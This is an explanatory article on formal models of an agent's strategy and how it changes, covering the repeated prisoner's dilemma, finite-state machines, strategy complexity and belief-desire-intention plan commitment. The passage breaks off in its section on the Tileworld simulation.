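# Formal models of an AI agent's strategy and how it changes

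## Actions, histories and strategies

In game theory and artificial intelligence, a strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent would do in every situation it might meet, while an action is what the agent does at one moment. Economists, logicians, computer scientists and machine-learning researchers have modelled strategies formally as functions, small machines, incomplete plans, terms in a logic and variables in a causal diagram. Many have also tried to model how a strategy changes, since agents learn, reconsider and, in the case of some software, rewrite themselves. People now use these models to ask whether an AI system pursues a goal, adapts to its surroundings or keeps to a plan. In all of them, the question arises whether a change in an agent's behaviour means that its strategy has changed or that it has been following one longer strategy all along.

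### The basic definitions

The standard definitions come from the theory of games that unfold over time. An *action* is an option available to a player at some point in the game. A *history* is the sequence of actions so far and anything else the player has observed; it is empty before anyone has moved. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines a *strategy* as a function that assigns an available action to each history after which the player has to move. The artificial-intelligence textbook chapter *Representations of Games* has essentially the same definition, but with nodes of a game tree instead of histories.

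A player's strategy specifies an action after every history at which that player moves, including histories that the strategy itself rules out. In one of Osborne's examples, player 1 opens with C or D. D ends the game. After C, player 2 can either end the game or pass the move back to player 1, who then picks G or H. Player 1 therefore has four strategies, CG, CH, DG and DH, even though opening with D ends the game before player 1 could choose G or H. Osborne agrees with readers who think "strategy" is the wrong word for such an object, but he keeps the definition because game theorists want to know whether a threat would be worth carrying out, and that depends on what players would do at points the game may never reach.

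The meaning of the unreachable entries is less obvious. Osborne reads DG as a plan that allows for mistakes, in which player 1 intends to play D but would play G later if she had played C by mistake. In *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) instead interpret the unreachable entry as the other players' belief about what player 1 would do. They admit that this makes it awkward to talk of choosing a strategy, since people do not normally choose their own beliefs, let alone other people's.

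A *pure* strategy names one definite action at each history. A *randomised* strategy gives a probability for each action instead. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) defines it as a function

$$\rho: \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all histories and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ the set of probability distributions over the actions. Pure strategies are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, adds a restriction that is easy to miss: a player's rule can react to what the other player did, but not to the odds with which the other player did it.

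A player can also randomise by drawing one pure strategy at random before the game and sticking to it. If the player never forgets anything, this method and randomising at each move can give every course of play the same probability, so an observer cannot tell which one the player used.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour from numerical rewards, call a strategy a *policy*, as do causal modellers. Much of the work in reinforcement learning deals with policies that depend only on the current state. Ignoring the rest of the history doesn't reduce the rewards a policy can achieve if the state already contains everything in the history that affects what happens next and the rewards to come. A chess position nearly meets this condition, though a player also needs to know whether the king has moved and how often the position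 has occurred. If the state leaves out something relevant, two histories that need different responses look identical, and the policy has to treat them alike.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives these as the common values and traces them to Robert Axelrod's 1984 book. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet both players prefer 3 each to 1 each. In the repeated version, the same two players play round after round and see all earlier moves, so each can base the current move on them.

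Three strategies for this game are enough for most purposes. Under *always cooperate*, a player ignores the history. Under *tit-for-tat*, a player cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other's previous move. Under *grim trigger*, a player cooperates until the other first defects, and then defects for ever. Here is what each prescribes against an opponent who defects once, in round 2, and otherwise cooperates no matter what:

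| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | D | C | C | C | |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C | 14 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | 18 |

The totals make grim trigger look better than it is, because this opponent never retaliates. No strategy for the repeated game is best against every opponent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s but came fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication about twenty years later.

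Tit-for-tat depends only on the last round, which makes it a *memory-one* strategy. Grim trigger requires either the whole record or an extra state variable that records whether the opponent has ever defected. *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that extra state variables can sometimes replace a long memory, but the strategy must then include a rule for updating them. A natural next step is to write the strategy as a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of internal states.

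### How fast strategies outnumber actions

The prisoner's dilemma has two actions, cooperate (C) and defect (D). In the two-round game, a player must move at five histories: the start and the four possible results of round 1. A pure strategy picks C or D at each of the five, so there are $2^5 = 32$ pure strategies. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* writes strategies for another two-action game as five-line lists of this kind, and treats a list with one line missing as invalid.

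A third round adds sixteen histories, one for each possible result of the first two rounds. The total is then $1 + 4 + 16 = 21$ histories, which gives $2^{21} = 2{,}097{,}152$ pure strategies. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Iterated Games* lets users choose from the same number of strategies, because a rule that looks back at most two rounds also has 21 cases to cover. A fourth round raises the number of histories to 85 and the number of strategies to roughly $4 \times 10^{25}$.

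A limit on memory slows this down less than one might hope. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the number of strategies that read the last $M$ rounds of a game with $N$ players and $Q$ actions as

$$Q^{Q^{NM}}.$$

For the prisoner's dilemma that is 16 rules for a memory of one round and 65,536 for a memory of two.

Many of these strategies differ only in the actions they assign to histories that play never reaches. If a player's own first move is C, the actions its strategy assigns to histories beginning with its own D do not affect the outcome. Ignoring actions at unreachable histories leaves 8 distinct plans out of the 32 strategies for two rounds, and 128 out of the two million for three rounds.

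Observed behaviour reveals only part of a strategy. One complete play of the three-round game passes through three of the 21 histories. The record fixes the player's choices only at those three, so $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ pure strategies fit it. More data helps only if it comes from histories where the candidate strategies choose differently. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, paired in any combination, cooperate in every round. To tell them apart, an opponent has to defect once and then cooperate. In the round after the defection, always cooperate still cooperates while the other two defect. In the following round, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation, but grim trigger keeps defecting, so the test permanently ends cooperation with a player who follows it.

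### The puzzle of redescription

A player who plays tit-for-tat until the opponent first defects, and always defects from then on, is following a single strategy, grim trigger, although most people would describe this as a change of strategy. The player's rule and grim trigger prescribe the same action at every history. If the opponent has not yet defected, tit-for-tat prescribes cooperation, because it opens with cooperation and has had only cooperation to copy, and grim trigger prescribes cooperation too. If the opponent has defected at least once, both prescribe defection.

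This is a worse problem than the 262,144 strategies that fit one record. Those are different functions, so an experimenter who could replay the game from enough starting points would eventually find out which one the player had. But "tit-for-tat, then a switch" and "grim trigger throughout" give the same move at every history, including those that never occur, so behaviour alone does not show that a strategy changed.

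The match depends on which version of grim trigger one means. Slantchev distinguishes a "naive" version, in which only the other player's defection sets off the punishment, from a version in which the player's own defection also sets it off. The redescription matches the naive version, which is the one defined above. It differs from the other version at histories where the player has defected and the opponent never has. The two versions are therefore different functions, but a player following either one never defects first, so their play can differ only if the player defects by mistake.

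The same trick works very generally, because a strategy already covers every history. If an agent does one thing before some event and another after it, a single function can assign the earlier behaviour to histories without the event and the later behaviour to histories that contain it. Logicians have made this splicing of two strategies into a formal operation. Osborne and Rubinstein remark on a version of this limitation. A model in which each player picks a whole plan at the outset, they note, cannot describe a player who reconsiders after some events have unfolded. Their own model, the extensive game, lets a player reconsider the plan at every decision point, but the strategy it assigns to the player is still one function over all histories.

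A change of strategy can be redescribed as a single pure strategy only if the history includes whatever triggers the change. If an engineer replaces a program between rounds 5 and 6 and the history doesn't record it, two runs with the same history can continue differently, and no pure strategy describes both. To describe both with one strategy, the modeller can add the replacement to the history as an event, or treat it as chance and use a randomised strategy.

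For predicting moves in a fixed game, "the strategy changed" seems to mean no more than "the behaviour changed". This equivalence is less convincing when the game might include events that the model omits. For example, a player who decided on permanent punishment in advance might react quite differently to an apology than a player who gave up in anger in round 6. If so, the two would have different strategies in a model whose histories include apologies. In a model without such messages, they have the same strategy, and any real difference between them must lie in how each arrives at a move.

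Authors use the word "switch" even for changes within what they count as a single strategy, so the word doesn't show that the strategy itself has changed. *Cooperative equilibria in the finite iterated prisoner's dilemma* quotes an earlier definition of grim trigger on which any deviation makes a player "switch to other prespecified non-cooperative choices". Since those choices are specified beforehand, they are hardly a new strategy. Slantchev describes a three-phase strategy of limited retaliation, with instructions to "switch" from one phase to the next. The organisers of the later replication of Axelrod's tournament counted Omega tit-for-tat, one of the two top scorers, as one entry, although it measures how random the opponent seems and changes to unconditional defection when that measure passes a threshold.

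### Three senses of "strategy"

Writers use the word "strategy" in different senses. So far it has meant a complete rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every history. *Evolutionary games on graphs* defines it as an algorithm that takes the time and the history as input and outputs an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, similarly treats a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, and distinguishes it from an intention that a player forms during play.

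In ordinary speech, a strategy is closer to such an intention, a partial plan that serves a goal and guides particular actions. A firm whose strategy is to undercut its rivals presumably wants profit, and it uses the strategy to set thousands of prices, but it has not decided what to do in most of the situations it could face. Game theory's nearest equivalent is what Osborne calls a plan of action, which leaves out only the histories that the player's own choices exclude, and so omits much less than the firm's strategy does. Partial plans also complicate the puzzle by adding a third possible explanation for a change in behaviour, which is that the agent met a case its plan left open and then decided what to do.

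Finally, some authors use "strategy" to mean a rule for choosing among rules. Adaptive Pavlov, which won the tournament in which tit-for-tat came fourteenth, is a clear example. Its designer, Li, guessed which strategies other people would enter. The program plays tit-for-tat for six rounds, uses the replies to identify the opponent's type, and then plays whatever works best against that type. It cannot distinguish an unconditional cooperator from any other opponent that never defects first, so it fails to exploit unconditional cooperators. Li won because he correctly guessed that few people would enter them. In the simplest of the spatial models in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the rule for choosing among strategies is separate from the strategies themselves. Agents on a grid play their neighbours and occasionally adopt the strategy of a neighbour that has earned more.

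A modeller can treat whole strategies as the actions of a larger game. *Repeated Games* does this with always cooperate, always defect and grim trigger, for a prisoner's dilemma that continues after each round with probability $\delta$. Against grim trigger, a constant defector averages $5 - 4\delta$ per round and a cooperator averages 3. The defector therefore does better only when $\delta$ is below $1/2$; it averages 4 at $\delta = 1/4$ but 2 at $\delta = 3/4$. Grim trigger is a single action in the larger game, chosen once, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it is a rule that covers infinitely many histories.

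Whether a player has changed strategy can therefore depend on what "strategy" means. When Adaptive Pavlov classifies its opponent as a random player, it stops playing tit-for-tat in round 7 and starts to defect. This is a change of strategy if the word means the rule it is following at the time, but not if it means the complete rule that Li submitted, which has stayed the same since round 1.

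## When two agents have the same strategy

Two players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma might make the same moves against every possible opponent and still have different strategies, because a strategy also covers what a player would do after departing from it. Game theorists usually explain a strategy as a plan of action, but a plan of action does not need to cover what to do after failing to follow it. Rubinstein (1991) argued in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that this explanation does not fit how theorists use the term, and that the mismatch often causes confusion.

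### From 32 strategies to 8 plans

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, define a *reduced strategy*, which assigns an action to a history only if the player's own earlier moves in that history follow the strategy. This leaves out instructions for histories the player can't reach by following it.

In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who opens with C never uses the two entries of her strategy for histories that begin with her own D, so her plan needs only an opening move and a reply to each of the opponent's two possible opening moves. The same goes for a player who opens with D. A plan therefore consists of three two-way choices, which gives $2^3 = 8$ plans. The two unused entries can be filled in four ways, so each plan corresponds to four full strategies, for a total of $8 \times 4 = 32$ full strategies.

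The saving grows quickly. With $T$ rounds there are $2^{(4^T-1)/3}$ full strategies but only $2^{2^T-1}$ plans. For four rounds, that leaves 32,768 plans.

Osborne and Rubinstein call strategies with the same plan *outcome-equivalent*, meaning that they lead to the same course of play against any given opponents. The two versions of grim trigger differ only in whether the player's own defection also sets off the punishment, so they are different functions with the same plan.

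Theorists who care only about payoffs can merge strategies further. Suppose player 1 can end a game at once or continue, in which case she may later get to choose between two final outcomes. She has four strategies and three plans. If each player's payoff is the same under both final outcomes, the two plans in which she continues can be merged, leaving her with two options.

How far strategies can safely be merged depends on what one wants to find out. Plans are enough to find the outcomes of *Nash equilibria*, combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. They are not enough to find *subgame perfect equilibria*, in which each player's strategy must also be the best available after every history, including those the players never reach. For example, a Nash equilibrium can include an empty threat that no player ever tests. To rule it out, one has to know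 what the player making the threat would do if another player tested it.

### What the surplus instructions could mean

Osborne and Rubinstein read the surplus entries as other players' beliefs, which makes it odd to speak of choosing a strategy. This reading also has less obvious drawbacks. In a game with three or more players, all the others must hold the same belief about any one player, even after she has done something nobody expected. And a theorist who considers only certain strategies, such as simple ones, also restricts what the players may believe about each other.

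The reading also makes subgame perfect equilibrium less attractive. In one of their examples, player 1 can end the game at once and get 2. If she continues, player 2 either stops, which gives her 0, or hands the move back, and she then chooses between getting 0 and getting 1. She can get at most 1 by continuing, so if she does continue, player 2 has to conclude that she is irrational, that she sees a different game, or that she made a mistake. Yet subgame perfection requires him to keep assuming that none of these is true.

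The problem gets worse in longer games. In the chain-store game, a store faces one potential competitor in each of many cities, one city at a time. When a competitor enters, the store can fight, which gives both 0, or cooperate, which gives both 2. The store has no reason to fight in the last city, so it has none in the city before, and so on back to the first. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, it cooperates with every entrant. If the surplus entries are beliefs, then a competitor who has watched the store fight in city after city still expects it to cooperate. Osborne and Rubinstein think it more reasonable to expect another fight, especially if many cities remain.

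Rubinstein endorses the view that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that make the plan optimal. Two players could then have the same plan but different strategies, because other players expect different things of them if they deviate from the plan. This view is hard to apply to an agent acting alone, since no other player holds beliefs about what it would do. For such an agent, the parts of the strategy that go beyond the plan more naturally describe what it would do after deviating by mistake.

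Roy (2005) sees less need for a new interpretation. He argues in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* that the concept of strategy can already handle the plans and intentions of ideal agents. He gives plans a larger role in models of agents with limited reasoning powers, for whom working out which decision they face is as important as finding the best move. Modellers can also drop the surplus entries and keep much of the theory. *Behavior and deliberation* characterises the outcomes of backward induction, which is reasoning from the last move to the first, with models that record only what the players actually do.

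### Kuhn's theorem

A player can randomise with a *mixed* strategy, by picking one complete pure strategy at random before the game, or with a *behavioural* strategy, by picking an action at random at each decision, independently of the other picks.

Harold Kuhn proved in the early 1950s that mixed and behavioral strategies are interchangeable in a finite game for a player with *perfect recall*, who never forgets what she has done or known. For every strategy of either kind, there is one of the other kind that gives each course of play the same probability. This result is often called Kuhn's theorem, although Osborne and Rubinstein use that name for his theorem that every finite game with perfect information has a subgame perfect equilibrium.

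Their proof shows how to translate a mixed strategy into a behavioural one. Let $\pi(h)$ be the total probability of the pure strategies that agree with all the player's own moves in history $h$. At $h$, the behavioural strategy plays action $a$ with probability

$$\beta(h)(a) = \frac{\pi(h,a)}{\pi(h)}.$$

Suppose a player tosses a fair coin to decide between always cooperating and always defecting. In the behavioural version, she cooperates in round 1 with probability 1/2. If she cooperates, the only strategy consistent with her record is always cooperate, so she cooperates with probability 1 from then on. Her later moves therefore depend on her first move instead of on a coin toss.

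This translation fails if she forgets her first move, because she must then cooperate in round 2 with the same probability $q$ however she opened. If $p$ is the probability that she opens with C, she plays C and then D with probability $p(1-q)$. The coin-tosser never does this, so to match the coin-tosser she needs $p = 0$ or $q = 1$. But if $p = 0$ she never cooperates twice, and if $q = 1$ she never defects twice, whereas the coin-tosser does each half the time. Translation in the other direction can fail for a player who cannot tell whether she has already moved, as in the absent-minded driver puzzle.

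### Strategies as machines

A table of all histories is not a plausible picture of what goes on inside a player, since in an endless game the table would be infinite. A finite-state machine is a more compact representation. It has a set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, an output function $f$ that assigns an action to each state, and an update function $\tau$. In each round the machine outputs $f(q)$, receives the opponent's move $a$, and goes to state $\tau(q,a)$. Here are the machines for always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger:

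| Machine | State | Output | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $q_0$ | C | $q_0$ | $q_0$ |
| Tit-for-tat | $q_0$ | C | $q_0$ | $q_1$ |
| | $q_1$ | D | $q_0$ | $q_1$ |
| Grim trigger | $q_0$ | C | $q_0$ | $q_1$ |
| | $q_1$ | D | $q_1$ | $q_1$ |

The tables for tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only in the cell for state $q_1$ when the opponent plays C. Against an opponent who always cooperates, all three machines stay in $q_0$ forever. A defection followed by cooperation distinguishes tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because the defection sends both to $q_1$ and, after the cooperation, their next states depend on the cell that differs.

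These machines take only the opponent's move as input, which is enough to represent a plan of action. To represent a full strategy, Osborne and Rubinstein also give the update function the machine's own move. The two versions of grim trigger then have different machines.

Different machines can implement the same strategy. For example, a machine for always cooperate could alternate between two states that both output C, and no opponent could detect the extra state. The smallest machine has one state for each class of histories, where two histories are in the same class if the strategy prescribes the same responses after both, whatever the opponent does next. Histories in different classes need different states because the strategy's later responses to them can differ. Elliott, Gu and colleagues (2022) use this rule in *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories* to define the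 agent with the smallest possible conventional memory, in a setting that also allows randomised responses. For tit-for-tat, the classes depend on whether the opponent's last move was a defection, and for grim trigger, on whether the opponent has ever defected. Each strategy has two classes, so neither machine in the table could be smaller.

Some strategies cannot be represented by a finite-state machine. One example is to cooperate in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and defect in all the others. Against an opponent who always makes the same move, a finite-state machine must eventually revisit a state, and from then on its moves repeat in a cycle. The gaps between this strategy's cooperative rounds keep growing, so the pattern never repeats.

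### A change of state or a change of machine

Machines make it possible to distinguish two things that "changing strategy" might mean. Osborne and Rubinstein pair two machines whose behaviour looks quite erratic. Player 1's machine cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for three rounds whatever happens, and then starts afresh. This takes four states. Player 2's machine, which has two states, opens with C, goes over to D once player 1 cooperates, and returns to C once player 1 defects. The first six rounds go as follows:

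| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | C | C | D | D | D | C |
| Player 2 | C | D | D | C | C | C |

In round 6 both machines are back in their initial states, so the five-round pattern repeats forever. The machines themselves stay the same throughout, and only their current states change. Somebody who saw only rounds 2 to 4 might mistakenly report that player 1 had given up on cooperation and player 2 had reformed.

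Changing the machine means changing its table. If a programmer overwrites that one cell of tit-for-tat's table, the result is grim trigger. Suppose she does this while the machine is in $q_0$ and the opponent is cooperating. The strategy changes immediately, but the machine still behaves as tit-for-tat would, perhaps for thousands of rounds, until the opponent defects and then cooperates again. Behaviour can also change while the strategy stays the same.

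The redescription of "tit-for-tat, then a switch" as grim trigger also works for machines. One can join the two-state machine for tit-for-tat to the one-state machine for always defect, so that the opponent's first defection moves play from the first machine to the second. Play then never reaches tit-for-tat's own defecting state. Removing that state leaves the two-state machine for grim trigger, in which nothing marks the move to defection as a switch of strategy.

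Here the redescription adds no complexity, but that is unusual. Describing a player who goes through ten unrelated strategies in response to events may take a single machine with nearly as many states as the ten separate machines combined. One could therefore say that the strategy really changed if the single-strategy description is much more complicated, but this test requires a measure of how complicated a strategy is.

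### Charging for states

The simplest measure is the number of states. Rubinstein in 1986, and Abreu and Rubinstein in 1988, studied what happens when the players care about this number. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, each player picks a finite machine to play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs and some discounting of future rounds. Each player wants a high payoff and, other things equal, a machine with fewer states. One way to model this is to subtract a small fixed amount from a player's payoff for every state in its machine.

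Without a charge for each state, two grim triggers are in equilibrium if both players care enough about the future. Even a tiny charge breaks this equilibrium. Two grim triggers never defect against each other, so neither ever enters its defecting state, $q_1$. Either player can delete that state, keep the same payoff and avoid the charge for it. The remaining machine always cooperates, so the other player can exploit it. In general, two machines can be in equilibrium only if play visits every state of both, which also rules out a pair of tit-for-tats.

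Cooperation can survive if both players begin by carrying out the punishment they threaten for defection. Osborne and Rubinstein give a four-state machine that defects for three rounds, then cooperates until the opponent defects, when it starts again from the beginning. Two such machines earn 1 each for three rounds and 3 each from then on. A player who defects during the cooperative phase gets 5 and then at most 1 in each of the next three rounds. The total is at most 8 over four rounds instead of 12, so a patient player has no reason to defect. The machine also has no spare states, because it needs three to count the opening defections and one to cooperate.

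The penalty for extra states also restricts how players can act in equilibrium. If one player takes the same action in two different rounds, the other must do so too. Osborne and Rubinstein explain this with two paratroopers, one of whom has to jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. Counting is a strain, so the second would rather watch the first and jump right after her. But then nobody checks the first paratrooper's count, so she can stay in the plane. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players therefore either match each other's moves in every round or never do. For example, two two-state machines can take turns defecting, which gives each player 5 in one round and 0 in the next.

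All this assumes that players choose their machines before play begins and can't change them afterward. If they could, they would want to delete the states that produce the opening defections as soon as those defections were over. For players who put payoff first and use the number of states only to break ties, every equilibrium that includes mutual cooperation has such an opening phase. So if the machines must also be in equilibrium after every history, no equilibrium includes mutual cooperation. Whether an agent can change its strategy during play therefore affects which strategy it would adopt at the start.

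These results depend heavily on how complexity is measured. Osborne and Rubinstein call their measure naive and say that different measures may suit different circumstances. They also point out that the model doesn't limit a player's ability to find the best machine, though this is in some ways harder than finding the best strategy when complexity isn't penalized.

### How much an agent has to remember

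Counting states gives a state that the machine hardly ever enters the same weight as one it is in most of the time. Researchers in complexity science use a measure called *statistical complexity*, which takes frequency into account. It is the average amount of information in the memory of the smallest machine,

$$C = -\sum_i \pi_i \log_2 \pi_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the long-run proportion of time that the machine spends in state $i$. This depends on the opponent as well as the strategy. Against somebody who defects at random in 10% of rounds, tit-for-tat has a complexity of about 0.47 bits. Grim trigger has the same number of states, but its complexity is 0, because sooner or later it will be in $q_1$ and stay there. The measure thus ignores the one thing grim trigger has to remember, which is a little surprising and comes from looking only at the long run.

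The ranking of strategies by complexity can also depend on the physics of the agent's memory. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) compares two agents that simulate particle detectors. At each time step a particle either arrives or doesn't. Alice reports whether a particle arrived one step earlier, which is the same strategy as tit-for-tat. Bob reports immediately but misses an arriving particle with probability $\alpha$. After each detection he spends one step resetting, during which he reports no particle even if one arrives. Each agent needs two states.

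Suppose a particle arrives in 80% of steps and $\alpha$ is 1/2. With ordinary memory, the model gives a complexity of 0.72 bits for Alice and 0.86 for Bob, so Bob's strategy is more complex. With quantum memory, Alice still needs 0.72 bits but Bob needs only about 0.52, so Alice's strategy is more complex.

This is because a quantum system can store two states that are only partly distinguishable, which takes less memory. Alice can't use this because her two states always require different reports in the next step, whereas Bob's often require the same one. If no particle arrives, he reports nothing in either state, and if one does, he may miss it. Kechrimparis and colleagues also prove that, with either kind of memory, an agent must store at least as much information as past inputs and outputs carry about future outputs, given the future inputs.

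A quantum agent can need far less memory than an ordinary agent to carry out the same strategy. Elliott and colleagues consider strategies that depend on a continuous quantity, such as a position or a time. As an ordinary agent tracks the quantity more precisely, the memory it needs grows without limit. A quantum agent can sometimes avoid this unlimited growth.

So a claim that one strategy is simpler than another has to specify how simplicity is measured. This weakens the test for a real change of strategy. If "the agent changed strategy once" is the simpler description by one measure and "the agent followed one long strategy" is simpler by another, someone still has to justify the choice of measure.

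### Same behaviour, different algorithm

Two different programs can play tit-for-tat. One stores the opponent's last move and repeats it. The other keeps a transcript of the whole match and looks up the opponent's last move each round. They compute the same function and have the same minimal machine, so no opponent could tell them apart by their moves. But the transcript program needs more memory as the match goes on, and it will eventually run out. Also, if a fault erases the opponent's most recent move, the transcript program copies the move before it, while the other program has nothing to copy.

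An agent's plan is enough to work out the payoffs against a given opponent. Judging a threat or predicting what happens after a slip requires the full strategy. How the agent will behave after damage or an edit, or after an event that the model's histories leave out, such as an apology, depends on its algorithm, and neither the plan nor the strategy helps much in predicting it.

An algorithm can also change while the strategy stays the same. If an engineer replaces the transcript program with the shorter one after round 5, the player will keep playing tit-for-tat.

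## Plans and sub-policies between goal and action

People don't usually work out a complete strategy for a day's errands. A woman who wants to read a certain book might decide to buy it on her way home and leave the route and method of payment for later. If she then walks past one bookshop and goes into another, she may surprise an observer, but her plan hasn't changed. Models can represent this with a lasting layer of plans between an agent's goal and its individual actions. They also need a rule for when the agent abandons a plan.

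### Why limited agents make plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a design for artificial agents. They start from the fact that thinking takes time. In decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes. A real agent that tried to recalculate this at every moment would often finish after the world had changed. Designers of most AI planning programs of the time avoided this problem by assuming that the world would not change during planning.

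A plan reduces how much an agent has to think about. Once she has decided to attend a meeting, she only has to work out how to get there. She can ignore options that would make her miss it, and she can arrange the rest of her day assuming she will be there. This saves no effort if she keeps asking herself whether to go, so her plans have to resist reconsideration.

Plans should also be partial, because an agent knows too little about the future for most details to be worth settling early. Leaving the means open also avoids needless conflicts. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan to buy the book, since a credit card would do. But the agent must fill in the gaps before it is too late to act.

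In the design that Bratman and his co-authors propose, a filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, without weighing them up. An override runs alongside the filter. It contains a list of conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway, and she may still decide to keep her plan. How well the override works depends on how often it goes off at the right moment:

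| | Thinking again would change the plan | Thinking again would not change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override goes off | The agent changes her plan | The agent wastes effort |
| Override stays silent | The agent misses an improvement | The agent saves effort |

Even the top left cell is not always a success. Bratman and colleagues point out that deliberation takes time, including when it sensibly ends in a new plan.

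Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a plan is outdated, replacing an outdated plan gains 5, and checking costs 1. The expected gain from checking is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, which is less than 1, so the agent should not check. More generally, if $p$ is the chance that the plan is outdated, $G$ the gain from replacing it and $c$ the cost of checking, a check is worthwhile only if

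$$pG > c.$$

In this example, a check is worthwhile only if $p$, the chance that the plan is outdated, is above 20%. If each step carries a 10% risk of making a current plan outdated, $p$ is 19% after two steps and about 27% after three, so a check first becomes worthwhile after the third step.

Suppose an alarm goes off for 80% of outdated plans and 20% of sound ones. After an alarm, the chance that the plan is outdated is about 31%, and a check is worth about 1.5. An agent that checks only after an alarm gains 0.14 per occasion on average, compared with 0 if it never checks and a loss of 0.5 if it always does. These figures assume that the alarm takes no computation, which is why the filter and override need to use much less computation than deliberation.

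An agent that abandons its plan after such a check can still count as having followed one strategy throughout, in the game theorist's sense of strategy. If the agent keeps its plan, an observer may see only a short delay.

### Conditions for giving up

Bratman's design leaves open exactly when an agent may drop a goal. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, gave a definition in logic. An agent has a *persistent goal* $p$ if it wants $p$ to become true, believes that $p$ is not true yet, and will not drop the goal before it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ never will be. In symbols, with $\Diamond$ for "eventually" and $\Box$ for "always",

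$$\text{GOAL}(\Diamond p) \wedge \text{BEL}(\neg p) \wedge \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(p) \vee \text{BEL}(\Box \neg p),\ \neg \text{GOAL}(\Diamond p)\big).$$

BEFORE means that its first condition must hold before its second. To intend an action is then, roughly, to have a persistent goal of having done it while believing one was about to do it.

The agent is committed to the end, not to any particular means. If the bookshop is shut, the woman can try the library without giving up her goal of getting the book. But she has to keep looking even if she loses interest in reading it, because that is not a permitted reason for stopping. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such an agent fanatical. Cohen and Levesque also have a relativised version, in which the agent may drop the goal when it comes to believe that some further specified condition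 holds, such as that a friend has lent the woman a better book.

Munindar Singh, in the book chapter *Intentions*, makes a more basic objection: in Cohen and Levesque's theory, persistence is enough for success. Suppose that no agent keeps a goal forever, and that this agent never comes to think its goal impossible. It must eventually drop the goal, and it can do so only once it believes that it has succeeded. If its beliefs about this are reliable, it has succeeded. The agent doesn't need to know how to achieve the goal, or even act on it, for this conclusion to follow. Singh considers this a major weakness, and the conclusion does seem wrong, since people often persist sincerely with things they can't do.

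In their *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) model, Rao and Georgeff treat intentions as a basic notion alongside beliefs and goals, instead of defining them from the other two. Rao and Georgeff (1995) later described the three attitudes as an agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. Formally, each attitude is a set of possible worlds, and each world is a tree of possible futures. The branches of a tree represent what the agent can choose, and the differences between trees represent what it doesn't know. An agent intends whatever is true in all the worlds it has committed to bringing about.

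This lets an agent foresee a side effect without intending it. A patient who believes that fillings always hurt can intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain. If the filling turns out to be painless, she has done all she intended, whereas a patient who had also intended the pain would still have an unfulfilled intention.

Because intentions are basic, Rao and Georgeff can describe agents with different conditions for dropping them. A *blindly committed* agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also drops it when it no longer believes success is possible, and an *open-minded* agent when it no longer has the goal. For an agent that intends to get a book, the differences are as follows:

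| What the agent comes to believe or want | Blindly committed | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the book | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| No copy exists any more | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| It no longer wants the book | Continues | Continues | Stops |

The three agents act alike until one of the last two cases comes up. None of the conditions involves a cost, though, and Singh doubts that any purely qualitative rule can determine how long an agent should persist. His partial rule is that an agent does not revise its strategy as long as it can proceed with it. Many robots and planning programs work this way and revise their plans only on failure. Such an agent can still benefit from luck, because Singh builds strategies out of abstract steps such as "get the door open". If somebody else opens the door, that step is complete and the agent moves on without changing its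 strategy. But the agent can't abandon a workable plan for a much better one.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated world for measuring the value of commitment. An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by filling holes with tiles. Objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets, so a plan can become useless while the agent is still carrying it out.

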